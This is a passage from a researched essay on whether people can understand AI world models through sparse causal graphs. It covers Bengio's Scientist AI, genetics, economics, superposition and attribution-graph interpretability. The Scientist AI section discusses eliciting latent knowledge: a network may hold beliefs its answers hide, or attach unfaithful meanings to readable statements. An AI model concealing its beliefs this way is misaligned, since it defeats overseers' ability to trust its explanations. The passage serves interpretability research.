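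Finally, Goyal and Bengio assume that changes in the world usually originate in one or a few variables or mechanisms. An action happens at one place and time, so it can directly affect only a few things. Locking a door in a maze may change the best route from almost everywhere, but "someone locked the door" fully explains the change. When people can't explain a change in a few existing words, they sometimes invent a new word. Goyal and Bengio present these ideas as hypotheses and say that how to combine them efficiently in a single system is mostly an open question.

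### From small factors to explanations people can state

These assumptions suggest an argument that people could comprehend a world model. If the model consists of small factors, and its variables match words, a person can state each factor in a sentence or two. People can work through sentences one at a time, so they could eventually understand the whole model. Bengio makes a more modest claim, that his approach would make it easier for an agent to put its high-level state into words.

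One weakness of the argument is that a readable factor can contain a variable that is hard to understand. The encoder has to compute from perhaps a million pixels whether the pile leans, and the prior doesn't limit how complicated the encoder may be. Someone who has read the factor knows what the network infers from a lean, but not what it counts as a lean. This matters in borderline cases, such as a pile with one block jutting out and another balancing it.

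The argument also depends heavily on the requirement that variables match words. Suppose coin tosses set the twenty switches of the odd-number lamp. A learner that can use only the lamp and the switches as variables, with at most four in each factor, will do no better than guessing. But if it can add variables for whether the running count of switches that are on is odd, factors with three variables each are enough to predict the lamp perfectly.

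Any yes/no rule about finitely many inputs can be split up this way. Computer chips do it with gates that have two inputs and one output, although a rule with no pattern may need an enormous number of gates. So a limit on factor order rules out very little by itself, because a model could have only tiny factors and still consist mostly of variables that nobody has a word for.

Even with variables that match words, the prior only favors models that people can state. It doesn't show that the most accurate model has that form. Goyal and Bengio acknowledge that priors can be imperfect, that this shows most with large datasets, and that even good priors may help less when data is plentiful. A developer with a huge dataset might therefore get better predictions without the prior, and people would then have to comprehend the resulting network.

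In reply, Goyal and Bengio argue that we should judge a model by how well it performs in new situations, and that models with the right structure perform better in them. They cite a 2019 experiment with two variables, A and B, where A causes B. One model stored P(A) and P(B | A), and the other stored P(B) and P(A | B). Both fitted the original data equally well. The experimenters then changed the distribution of A and compared how fast the models adapted.

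If A and B have 10 possible values each, the first model has to relearn only the 9 free numbers in P(A) and can keep the 90 in P(B | A), while the second may have to relearn all 99. In the simulations, the model with the right causal direction adapted faster, and its advantage was greatest after only about 10 to 30 new samples. With enough samples, both models recovered completely and made indistinguishable predictions.

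This is fairly good evidence that a correct causal model helps after a sudden change, when there are few new examples to learn from, as is common for an agent in a changing world. However, the experiment compared two directions of one causal arrow, so it doesn't show that sparse models beat dense ones. If each effect in the world had fifty interacting causes, a change to one mechanism would still leave the others as they were, and the correct dense model would have the same kind of advantage. Similarly, the robust agent in Richens and Everitt's theorem learns the environment's causal graph whether it is sparse or dense. Goyal and Bengio also mention evidence that networks generalise better when their modules communicate through discrete codes, but this supports a simpler bottleneck more than it supports small factors.

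Limited data is a better reason to expect small factors, or at least simple ones. Twenty yes/no causes have more than a million possible combinations, so a network trained on 10,000 examples has seen fewer than 1% of them. If the effect depends on all twenty causes and follows no pattern, even a powerful network can only guess at the rest. But a network may learn a pattern that people would not notice or could not easily describe.

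### Scientist AI's natural-language variables

In more recent work, Bengio tries to make the variables readable by design. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world without having goals of its own. Its world model would generate theories about causes, and a neural network called the "inference machine" would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The theories would consist of statements in natural language or a formal language.

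The system gives more weight to theories that fit the data and to shorter theories. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival must make the data 1,024 times as probable to receive equal weight. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that this weighting will produce many simple mechanisms, each with as few variables as possible, which people will be able to read as they read scientific theories.

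Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, develop the design mathematically. Every variable is a statement that is true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". The training data distinguish established facts from claims someone has made, so "the author wrote X" can be true even if X is false. Given a question, a component called the Explainer proposes a few relevant statements. Another component, the Predictor, estimates their probabilities and averages over several sets of them to get an answer. A user can read the statements as an explanation. The Predictor can also answer without any intermediate statements.

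In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues allow a variable to have any finite number of direct causes, so factors don't have to be small. They treat a causal model as a computer program and suggest a prior that favours shorter descriptions. The one-line rule about twenty sprinklers takes very few bits to describe, while an arbitrary table for twenty causes takes about a million. Penalising description length seems better than penalising factor order, because it counts against dense mechanisms only if they also need long descriptions. But a short description can still be hard to understand, and the language includes mathematics and code of unlimited length, so a program with a million lines could count as a statement.

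Some knowledge will not fit into short statements, and part of it will be in the inference machine. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that the system's intuitive answers will often be more precise than its explanations and will generally remain uninterpretable. Users are supposed to be able to ask for more and more detail about any part of an explanation, but this ability has not yet been demonstrated. A physicist may know the equations for flowing water but still rely in daily life on fast approximations that are hard to put into words. Similarly, the rules of Go fit on one page of code, but strong play takes a large neural network. The world model need not be incomprehensible as a result, since the rules of Go are easy to understand even though nobody can foresee all their consequences.

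A more serious problem would arise if the world model had no short theory for some part of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* allows the world model to include the parameters of a specialised machine learning predictor as a "last resort". The prior penalises such a theory for its length, but enough data can overcome the penalty. Suppose the predictor has a million parameters of 8 bits each, and each observation favours it over the best short theory by an average of 0.01 bits. After 800 million observations, the evidence offsets the extra 8 million bits, and from then on the system should prefer the opaque predictor. Even so, the predictor would be one opaque mechanism in a graph that people could otherwise read, which is better than one opaque network for everything.

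Limited computing power also affects which theories the system uses. The equations of quantum physics are short, but using them to predict the behaviour of large molecules takes far too much calculation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that the system will rely on approximate theories like those of chemistry and biology instead. People face the same difficulty, which is a reason to expect some of the system's concepts to resemble ours. But a system with much more computing power than we have might need different approximations, or fewer.

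A well-known objection to relying on such explanations is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano and colleagues described in 2021. A network may contain information that its answers don't reveal, because it has learned to predict what people would say. Bengio and colleagues reply that their training method makes the stated explanations contribute to the predictions, and penalises explanations that don't support their conclusions. They admit that this solves only part of the problem, because the network could still hold beliefs "not expressible as SAI [Scientist AI] statements". They argue that the system would probably be safe anyway, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors, which the training doesn't encourage. Even if they are right about safety, their argument doesn't help people understand the hidden beliefs.

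The network might also use a familiar sentence to mean something unfamiliar. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because the same statement has to fit with its paraphrases, its translations and many kinds of evidence, and a hidden meaning would make the model longer. They present this as an assumption to test in any actual system. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio mentioned this problem when asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, and said he could not completely rule it out. He suggested checking whether the statements mean the same to the system as to an ordinary language model. The risk is probably greatest where people have no word for a variable the network needs, because an explanation that used the nearest existing phrase would be readable but not faithful.

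## Whether the world itself has sparse causal structure

An accurate causal model has to be roughly as dense as the part of the world it describes, so whether Bengio's assumption is safe depends on how densely the world is connected.

### Physical laws couple few quantities at a time

One argument that the world is sparse starts from the question of why neural networks work. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) consider classifying million-pixel greyscale pictures as cats or dogs. Each pixel can take 256 values, so there are 256^1,000,000 possible pictures, far more than the roughly 10^78 atoms in the universe. An arbitrary rule would need a separate probability for each picture, yet networks with at most a few million weights classify such pictures well. The rules that matter in practice must therefore be a tiny and unusually simple fraction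 of all possible rules.

Lin and colleagues trace this simplicity to physics. They work with the negative logarithm of a probability, −ln P, which statistical physicists call the Hamiltonian. It can be written as a sum of terms that each multiply a few variables together, such as h₁₂x₁x₂ or h₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃. Undoing the logarithm turns the sum into a product:

P ∝ e^(−h₁₂x₁x₂) × e^(−h₁₂₃x₁x₂x₃) × …

Each term becomes a factor in a factor graph, and the factor's order is the number of different variables in the term. In physics, terms usually multiply two to four quantities. The maximum is four in the standard model of particle physics, and the usual equations for electromagnetism and fluid flow don't exceed it. This is close to Halford's limit on how many variables people can relate in their heads, though probably by coincidence.

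Small factors can still link everything to everything, as in Newton's theory of gravity, where the Sun and its eight planets form 36 pairs that all attract each other. Sparsity comes from locality, the further principle that things directly affect only what is next to them. Lin and colleagues illustrate its effect with a microphone that records air pressure at n successive moments. If the terms multiply at most two pressures, the Hamiltonian has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 adjustable numbers, or 501,501 for 1,000 moments. If only neighbouring moments interact, it has about 2,000. If the same rule also holds at every moment, it needs only three. Even gravity is local in Einstein's theory, where each planet responds only to the curvature of space and time at its own position. This requires an enormous number of extra variables, since the curvature has a value at every point.

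This simplicity can vanish if someone leaves out variables or mixes them together, as Lin and colleagues warn. Suppose the weather affects whether each of 100 lawns gets wet, and the lawns don't affect one another. One small factor per lawn, linking it to the weather, describes the whole system. But if nobody records the weather, each lawn becomes evidence about every other, and the distribution over the lawns generally no longer splits into small factors. Cameras, thermometers and surveys nearly always leave out or mix variables.

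*DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects to the argument on similar grounds. It argues that we need to explain how networks find the functions that recognise dogs from pixels, and that knowing physicists' favourite functions have few variables per term doesn't help much. Human vision, too, seems to rely on patterns among many pixels that comparing pixels in pairs would not reveal. The objection seems right at least in that locality among particles and fields doesn't imply that a dog, a price or a disease has few direct causes.

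Lin and colleagues argue that, at larger scales, complicated things usually arise through a sequence of simple steps. For example, about ten numbers describe the early universe as a whole. They fix the statistics of its ripples, which determine the faint radiation that still reaches us. Our galaxy and the receiver add radio noise to this radiation, and the Planck satellite recorded the combined signal as about a trillion numbers. Scientists can describe every step in a handful of articles and software packages. This is good evidence that much of the world is compressible, but something with a short description can still have a dense causal graph.

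Lin and colleagues also point out that an arbitrary rule about more than 260 yes/no variables would take more bits to write down than the universe has atoms. If everything depended on everything else in that way, neither people nor networks could learn anything. They evidently do, so much of the world must be simpler. However, this argument covers only the parts that someone has learned. Any part with no learnable pattern would look like random noise, as a well-encrypted message does, and people would presumably treat it as noise. Learnable structure need not be sparse, either. If 10,000 causes each add a little to an outcome, a learner needs only 10,000 numbers, which it can estimate from a large enough dataset.

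### Changes that touch few mechanisms

Goyal and Bengio assumed that changes in the world usually start in one or a few places. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), which Goyal and Bengio co-wrote, calls this the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. It holds that a small change in the data usually comes from changes to only a few factors of the causal model.

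In their example, the mix of altitudes, P(altitude), differs between weather stations in Austria and those in Switzerland, but the effect of altitude on temperature, P(temperature | altitude), is nearly the same in both countries. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, use the idea to find causal graphs. Roughly, their method compares data from several environments and selects the graph in which the fewest factors have to change. They prove that this finds the right graph with high probability, but the proof assumes that the hypothesis is true.

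The hypothesis is plausible for everyday changes such as a locked door. It is harder to apply to a pandemic, which changes how people work, shop and travel at once. Someone with only economic data will see nearly every factor shift, but they can trace these shifts to one source if they include the virus as a variable.

Even where the hypothesis holds, each mechanism may have many causes. A mutation in a single gene is a very local change, but that gene may be one of thousands that influence the same trait.

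### A long tail of weak causes

Most of the genetic variation in a typical trait comes from far more than 100 places in the genome. Genome-wide association studies showed this by comparing the DNA of very large numbers of people at millions of places. Geneticists had once expected fairly short lists of causes, and as late as 1989 a review of the field could not say whether the number was 5 to 20 or more than 100. In his talk *Omnigenic architecture of human complex traits*, Pritchard (2018) reported that the 108 places then reliably linked to schizophrenia accounted for only about 10% of the variance that genetics explained. He also gave an unpublished estimate that about half of all common single-letter differences in DNA are statistically associated with the disease. Far fewer of them need to be causes, because people tend to inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together. According to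 *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization*, most stretches of 100,000 letters seem to contribute to height.

*An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) proposed the "omnigenic" model to explain this. In this model, a limited number of core genes affect a trait directly, but gene regulatory networks are so interconnected that almost any gene active in the relevant cells can slightly alter the activity of the core genes. The active genes may outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more, so their tiny effects can add up to most of the total effect. *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance* (Liu, Li and Pritchard, 2019) later gave the model a mathematical form.

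The model is hard to test because researchers rarely know in advance which genes are core. In *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, Sinnott-Armstrong, Naqvi and colleagues (2021) therefore chose three substances in the blood whose biology is unusually well understood: urate (a waste product that can cause gout), the growth factor IGF-1 and testosterone. These traits should have short lists of causes if any traits do. They used data from about 300,000 people in Britain.

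The strongest results fit known biology well. The study found 222 separate genetic signals for urate, and six of the ten strongest were near genes for proteins that carry urate into or out of the blood in the kidneys. Earlier research had listed ten genes involved in this transport, and eight of them had a signal nearby. But apart from one variant with a large effect on urate, the best-understood groups of genes explained only about 10% of the heritability measurable in the study. The team conservatively estimated that about 10,000 variants affect each of the three traits.

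These results support two claims of the omnigenic model, that core genes exist and that they account for little of the variation. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues could not check whether the remaining influence travels through regulatory networks because they lacked data on the relevant cells.

A causal graph with only DNA variants and urate would have about 10,000 arrows into urate. If we add the activity of every gene as a variable, urate may have only a few dozen direct causes, and most of the arrows would then be in the network that regulates those genes. So a person can understand how the kidneys handle urate from a short list of genes, but that list explains little of why one person has more urate than another. Predicting that difference requires the long list of variants. The variants' effects seem to be mostly additive. The basic version of a polygenic score, which geneticists use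 to predict traits, adds up the estimated effects of a person's variants, so it needs thousands of numbers but no table of variant combinations.

Neural networks give a less direct reason to expect a long tail of minor links. As developers add weights and data, a network's prediction error tends to fall smoothly, following a power law. If a few strong links explained nearly everything, the error should level off once the network had learned them. One explanation for the smooth fall is that the world's causal graph has a few hubs with a large share of the links, and an enormous number of minor links that account for ever finer detail.

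Suppose, for example, that the importance of the nth strongest link is proportional to 1/n^1.5. The ten strongest links then account for 76% of the total, the first 1,000 for 97.6% and the first 100,000 for 99.76%. A person who knew only the ten strongest would have a good rough model. But reducing the unexplained share tenfold takes about a hundred times as many links, and a small graph always leaves some of the total unexplained.

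This is a reasonable guess about the world, but smooth scaling is weak evidence for it. The error would also fall smoothly if a network kept learning rarer and rarer unrelated facts, such as the birthplaces of minor politicians. A model made of a million such facts would be long but sparse, and a person could read it one entry at a time.

### The illusion of sparsity in economic data

In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) tested whether a few variables are enough to predict economic outcomes, using six well-known datasets with many possible predictors. Their model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of the predictors. Each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − q, and otherwise comes from a bell curve centred on zero. The data determine both q and the width of the curve. A narrow curve keeps the weights small, which lets the model use many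 predictors without fitting noise. Before seeing the data, they treated all values of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so the results could favour a sparse model or a dense one.

| Outcome | Possible predictors | Observations | Share of predictors favoured by the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | About 23% |
| Economic growth by country | 60 | 90 countries | Nearly all |
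| US stock market returns | 16 | 68 years | Unclear |
| Returns on individual US stocks | 144 | 1.4 million | Intermediate |
| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Very few |
| Court rulings on seized property | 138 | 312 | Nearly all |

Only the data on murder rates clearly favoured a sparse model. One predictor, the square of income, appeared in 65% of the models that fitted well, and the next most common in about 10%. For industrial production, the best models each used about 30 of the 130 predictors, but the set varied widely from model to model, and no predictor was consistently left out. Many economic indicators carry similar information, so one can often replace another. The best predictions came from averaging many models. Someone who saw only one of these models might conclude that its 30 variables were the ones that mattered, which is the illusion the economists warn about.

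Giannone and colleagues checked the method on simulated data with 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 affected the outcome. It recovered roughly the right share, except when the predictors explained very little of the outcome, when it tended to make the model look too sparse. The lasso, a standard technique that sets many weights to zero, greatly overstated the sparsity when all 100 predictors mattered. In a 2019 version of the paper, they noted that a clearer pattern of sparsity emerged only if they strongly favoured very small models in advance. A learner with a strong prior for sparse models may therefore find one in data like these whether or not the world is sparse, so finding one is poor evidence that the prior is correct.

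However, these models are built for prediction, and their weights are not causal links. Consumer confidence, for example, might affect spending directly but be missing from the data. Dozens of indicators could then each partly substitute for it, making the predictive model dense even though the causal graph was sparse. Giannone and colleagues add that density also depends on the choice of variables. If an outcome depends only on the average of 130 indicators, a model of it has 130 predictors or one, depending on whether the average counts as a variable.

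### Dense overall, sparse at each moment

A causal graph for a whole dataset has to include every link that ever matters, even if most are inactive at any moment. Suppose ten balls roll around a billiard table, and a model predicts each ball's position and velocity a hundredth of a second ahead. Any ball may eventually hit any other, so the complete graph needs 100 arrows, one from each ball's present state to each ball's next state. While the balls roll freely, each depends only on its own present state, so 10 arrows are enough. A collision between two balls adds two more for that step. If there is one collision every twenty steps on average, the graph for a single step averages 10.1 arrows, about a tenth of the full number.

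Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) argue that this is typical of physical interactions. Any two cars can affect each other when they are close, so a single graph for all traffic is often almost fully connected, though the paper doesn't measure how dense it is. Their system, SPARTAN, draws a new graph at each moment. It is a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, and it predicts the next state of every object in a scene. For each pair of objects, it uses their current states to determine whether information may pass from one to the other. Training removes as many of these connections as possible while keeping the predictions about as accurate as those of a fully connected model.

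They tested it on a version of the video game Pong, on a physics simulation called CREATE with balls, ladders and cannons, and on recordings of real traffic. The table gives the average number of arrows by which each learned graph differed from the correct one, so lower is better. For traffic, the "correct" graphs were people's subjective judgements of which vehicles mattered to the driver.

| Test | SPARTAN | Ordinary transformer | One fixed graph |
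|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.51 | 6.37 | 5.42 |
| CREATE | 1.17 | 6.29 | 8.77 |
| Traffic | 6.84 | 10.6 | Not tested |

SPARTAN predicted about as well as the ordinary transformer in all three tests and was much less sensitive to things that shouldn't matter. When the researchers removed irrelevant objects from CREATE, SPARTAN's error changed by 29%, compared with 138% for the ordinary transformer and 74% for the model with a fixed graph. In Pong, the fixed graph did just as well as SPARTAN on this measure because mostly the same links are active throughout the game. The researchers gave the system separate objects as input in every test, so the results don't show that a network can find sparse structure from raw pixels.

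In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) measured how often such structure occurs in eight standard simulations for training robots, such as a running cheetah, a finger that spins an object and a cup that catches a ball on a string. They recorded a million time steps of each. At each step, they calculated how much a tiny change in each current variable would alter each variable at the next step. They counted a link as absent if this number was zero (below 10^−15) in every sample.

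In four of the eight simulations, every possible link between state variables was present. In the cheetah and a walking robot, 17 of 324 possible links were absent (5%), in a swimming robot 30 of 256 (12%), and in a simple two-jointed arm 3 of 16 (19%). These figures are upper limits, because a link that was zero in every sample might be active in a situation that was never sampled. Every motor command affected every state variable at some point.

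Many links switched off part of the time. More links were zero when the finger wasn't touching the object than when it was pushing it, and more were zero in the ball and cup when the string was loose. The patterns lasted for a while and then changed abruptly, often when things came into or out of contact. A link that switched off usually stayed off for fewer than 50 steps, in runs of up to 1,000 steps.

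The robots are probably a hard case for sparsity. Their limbs are rigid, so a twist at one joint moves the rest of the body almost at once. The test also counts links no matter how weak they are, so it doesn't measure how many a person would need for a good approximation. Still, the simulations have at most 18 state variables, and researchers had often assumed that systems like these were sparse.

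Pandaram and colleagues then trained ordinary two-layer networks to imitate the simulations. The networks' predictions had several orders of magnitude fewer absent links than the simulations. So a learned model can be denser than the system it describes, because it may contain weak links that the system lacks. Penalizing all links made the networks sparser but less accurate. Penalizing only the links absent from the simulations made the networks sparser without reducing accuracy, but this requires already knowing which links are absent.

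Graphs that change from moment to moment help people only if they can easily tell which one applies. For the billiard balls, one rule about contact covers all 45 pairs, and another describes what happens in a collision. But if a link switched on only for certain irregular combinations of twenty other variables, the graph at each moment could be tiny and the rule for choosing it could still be as hard to understand as a dense table.

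Even for the billiard table, whether the causal structure is sparse depends on how far ahead the model predicts in a single step and how much accuracy we want. At one collision every twenty steps, there are about 50 collisions in ten seconds, so if the model has to predict ten seconds ahead in a single step, nearly every ball's position depends on where nearly all the others started. Gravity also links every pair of balls, but over ten seconds the attraction between two balls a metre apart moves each of them by less than a nanometre. Nobody would include that link unless later collisions magnified its effect enough to matter.

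Whether the world has sparse causal structure depends most on the variables used to describe it. Giannone and colleagues point out that, once a predictive model is known, one can always construct new variables in which that model is sparse. For example, one could define a single variable as "whatever the dense model predicts". A sparse description therefore helps people only if they can learn to recognise its variables without running the dense model first.

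## Recovering a sparse causal graph from a densely wired network

Neurons, the units that make up a network's layers, are usually a poor choice of variables for describing what the network computes. In a language model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and connects to thousands of other neurons. With better variables, the same network might have a sparse causal graph. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how networks compute their outputs, have built tools to find such variables. These tools produce sparse graphs, but they would tend to do so for any network, so it takes care to tell how much of the sparsity comes from the network itself.

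### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons may respond to unrelated things because of superposition, since features that outnumber the neurons have to share them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated this in very small networks. Suppose a layer has two neurons but needs to record three features of a text: whether it mentions chess, rain or Portugal. If the features are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with each feature's direction at 120° to the others:

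chess = (1, 0), rain = (−0.5, 0.87), Portugal = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store several features at once, the network multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds the results. To read a feature back, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the products, and changes a negative total to zero, an operation called ReLU. Before ReLU, multiplying and adding in this way gives 1 for a feature's direction with itself and −0.5, called interference, for that direction with either of the others.

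| Text mentions | Stored pair | Readings before ReLU (chess, rain, Portugal) | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Chess and rain | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A topic is recovered perfectly when it appears alone, at half strength when two appear together, and not at all when all three do. If each topic independently appears in 5% of texts, only 0.7% of texts mention more than one, so errors are rare. If each appears in half of texts, that share rises to 50%. Superposition therefore works well only for features that are rarely active.

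Elhage's team observed this in networks with two neurons trained on five features. When all five features were always active, the network stored only the two most important. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Larger layers can store far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In a layer with 1,000 neurons, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 in magnitude, so they interfere little.

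The triangle also shows how dense weights can mislead. The topics are unrelated, but every feature has a non-zero connection to every reading, so someone who drew a causal graph from the connections would conclude that rain suppresses both chess and Portugal. When a text has a single topic, ReLU removes the interference entirely.

Elhage and colleagues proposed that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones in which each feature has its own neuron. They also showed that a small network can compute with features in superposition, at least for a function as simple as the absolute value, but they thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. If their hypothesis is right, dense weights aren't evidence of a dense causal model. But the toy networks show only that superposition works better when features are rarely active, and rarely active features can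 still be densely linked to each other.

Later studies of such toy networks examine when features share space and when the network drops them. According to *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), interference grows from slight to substantial as the number of features per neuron rises. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that networks with 1,000 possible features tend to represent each one almost fully or not at all, and to represent frequent ones better. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes an intermediate state in which features overlap and the network still drops some of them. So even a perfect method for undoing superposition would recover only the features that the network kept.

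### A network that adds by rotating

The best-known example of a simple algorithm behind unreadable weights is a small network that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap around, as on a clock where 9 + 7 = 4. Nanda, Chan and colleagues described it in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). The network adds whole numbers modulo 113, so any total of 113 or more is reduced by 113. It has over 200,000 weights, and at first sight nothing about them suggests addition.

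Nanda's team worked out that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On the clock, 9 is at 270° and 7 is at 210°. They add up to 480°, which is one full turn plus 120°, the position of 4. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

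For 9 and 7, these give −0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 120°. The network then scores each possible answer by cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. The right answer gets the highest score, 1.

With 113 positions on the clock, a single calculation would score the right answer 1 and its neighbours 0.998, a gap too small to be reliable. The network therefore does the calculation five times, multiplying the angles by a different number each time (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and adds up the scores. If the five scores count equally, the right answer gets 5 and its neighbours get about −2. This formula accounts for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

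The causal graph is tangled when its variables are the neurons, but easy to read when they are the cosines and sines, because each step then either combines four numbers or adds up separate scores.

This algorithm is harder to follow than ordinary addition because it is unfamiliar, not because it is dense, and anyone who remembers some trigonometry can get past that. A programmer can write modular addition in one short line, and someone who saw the trigonometric version without comments might not realise that it adds. This will often be a problem, because people who want to understand a network have to understand the method it uses, which may not be the simplest one for the task. A better reason for caution is that modular addition has a very short rule, and nobody expects a few lines to be enough for recognising tens of thousands of kinds of object.

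### Finding features with a second network

In a language model nobody knows the features in advance, so researchers train a second network to find them. A sparse autoencoder takes the activations x of one layer, expands them into a much longer list of features f, and reconstructs the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x̂ = W₂f + b₁

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x while most features stay at zero. Some autoencoders penalise active features. Others, like the one that *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to a network trained on neural recordings, keep only the k largest features and set the rest to zero. Researchers then label each feature from the passages that activate it most strongly.

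The pressure towards few active features is essential because the activations alone don't determine the features. In the triangle, the three directions add up to zero, so chess at strength 0.5 gives the same stored pair as chess at 0.9 with rain and Portugal both at 0.4. A sparse autoencoder will return chess at 0.5, which is almost certainly correct if each topic is rare. But if most texts mix all three topics, the autoencoder will give a sparse description of dense features and still reconstruct the activations perfectly.

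An autoencoder shows what a layer represents, but not how the network computes it. In a language model, attention layers move information between tokens (words or parts of words), and blocks of neurons called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each token. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input using only a few active features, so it can stand in for the MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

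### From one prompt to an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to trace how a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, arrived at particular answers. In one example, the research model completed the acronym of an invented organization, continuing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG".

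They began by replacing the model's MLPs with a trained transcoder. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active at each token. On its own, this replacement model agreed with the original about the most likely next token in 50% of tests. (The tests included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.)

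They then fitted the replacement model to a single prompt. They recorded the original model's attention patterns on that prompt and held them fixed, along with the scaling factors inside the network. Wherever the transcoder's output differed from the original MLP's, they added the difference back as an "error node". With these corrections, the fitted model gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may compute it by a different mechanism.

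The next step was to calculate the arrows. With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The result is an attribution graph, which shows the features active on that prompt and their direct effects on one another and on the answer. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of arrows.

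To prune the graph, the researchers ignored whether each arrow was positive or negative, and rescaled the arrows into each node so that they added up to 1. A node's influence on the answer is then the total strength of all the paths between them, where the strength of a path is the product of its arrows. Suppose the answer gets 60% of its input from feature P, and P gets 90% of its input from Q and 10% from R. Then Q's influence through P is 54% and R's is 6%. If A is the table of rescaled arrows, a single formula adds up the paths of every length:

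A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The algorithm keeps the nodes that carry roughly 80% of the influence on the answer, then the arrows that carry roughly 98% of what remains.

Finally, the researchers grouped similar features by hand and labeled each group. In the simplified acronym graph, each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" connects to features for saying its first letter, and those features connect to "DAG".

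Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers tested it by altering the model's features and checking whether the effects matched the graph. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, its graph has one path that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 expected if the last digits were 6 and 6.

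### How much the graphs leave out

Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of about 500. Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, which is why the hand-grouping is necessary. Ameisen and colleagues measured the cost of pruning by a graph's completeness, which is roughly the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens in the graph. Error nodes and pruned nodes count against it. For another acronym prompt, they pruned the same graph to four different sizes:

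| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 137 | 83% |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 70% |
| 0.7 | 27 | 58% |

A graph with 27 nodes is small enough to study in one sitting and covers 58% of the total. Raising that to 87% takes 209 more nodes. This pattern resembles the long tail of weak causes in the genetics of urate.

Completeness partly counts paths that reach an error node when traced back from the answer. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced from the answer back to the prompt. On one example prompt, completeness was 80% but the replacement score was 61%, so about two fifths of the influence on the answer started at error nodes, which nobody can interpret. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score was 37%.

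Error nodes sometimes hide everything of interest. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-spelling request for malware, but the team could not trace the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular words. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The graph shows that this came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to it because "Aunt" came just before it. Including such effects would require considering features in pairs, which would make the graph much larger. The existing graphs are therefore sparse partly because they leave out a kind of dependence that the model relies on.

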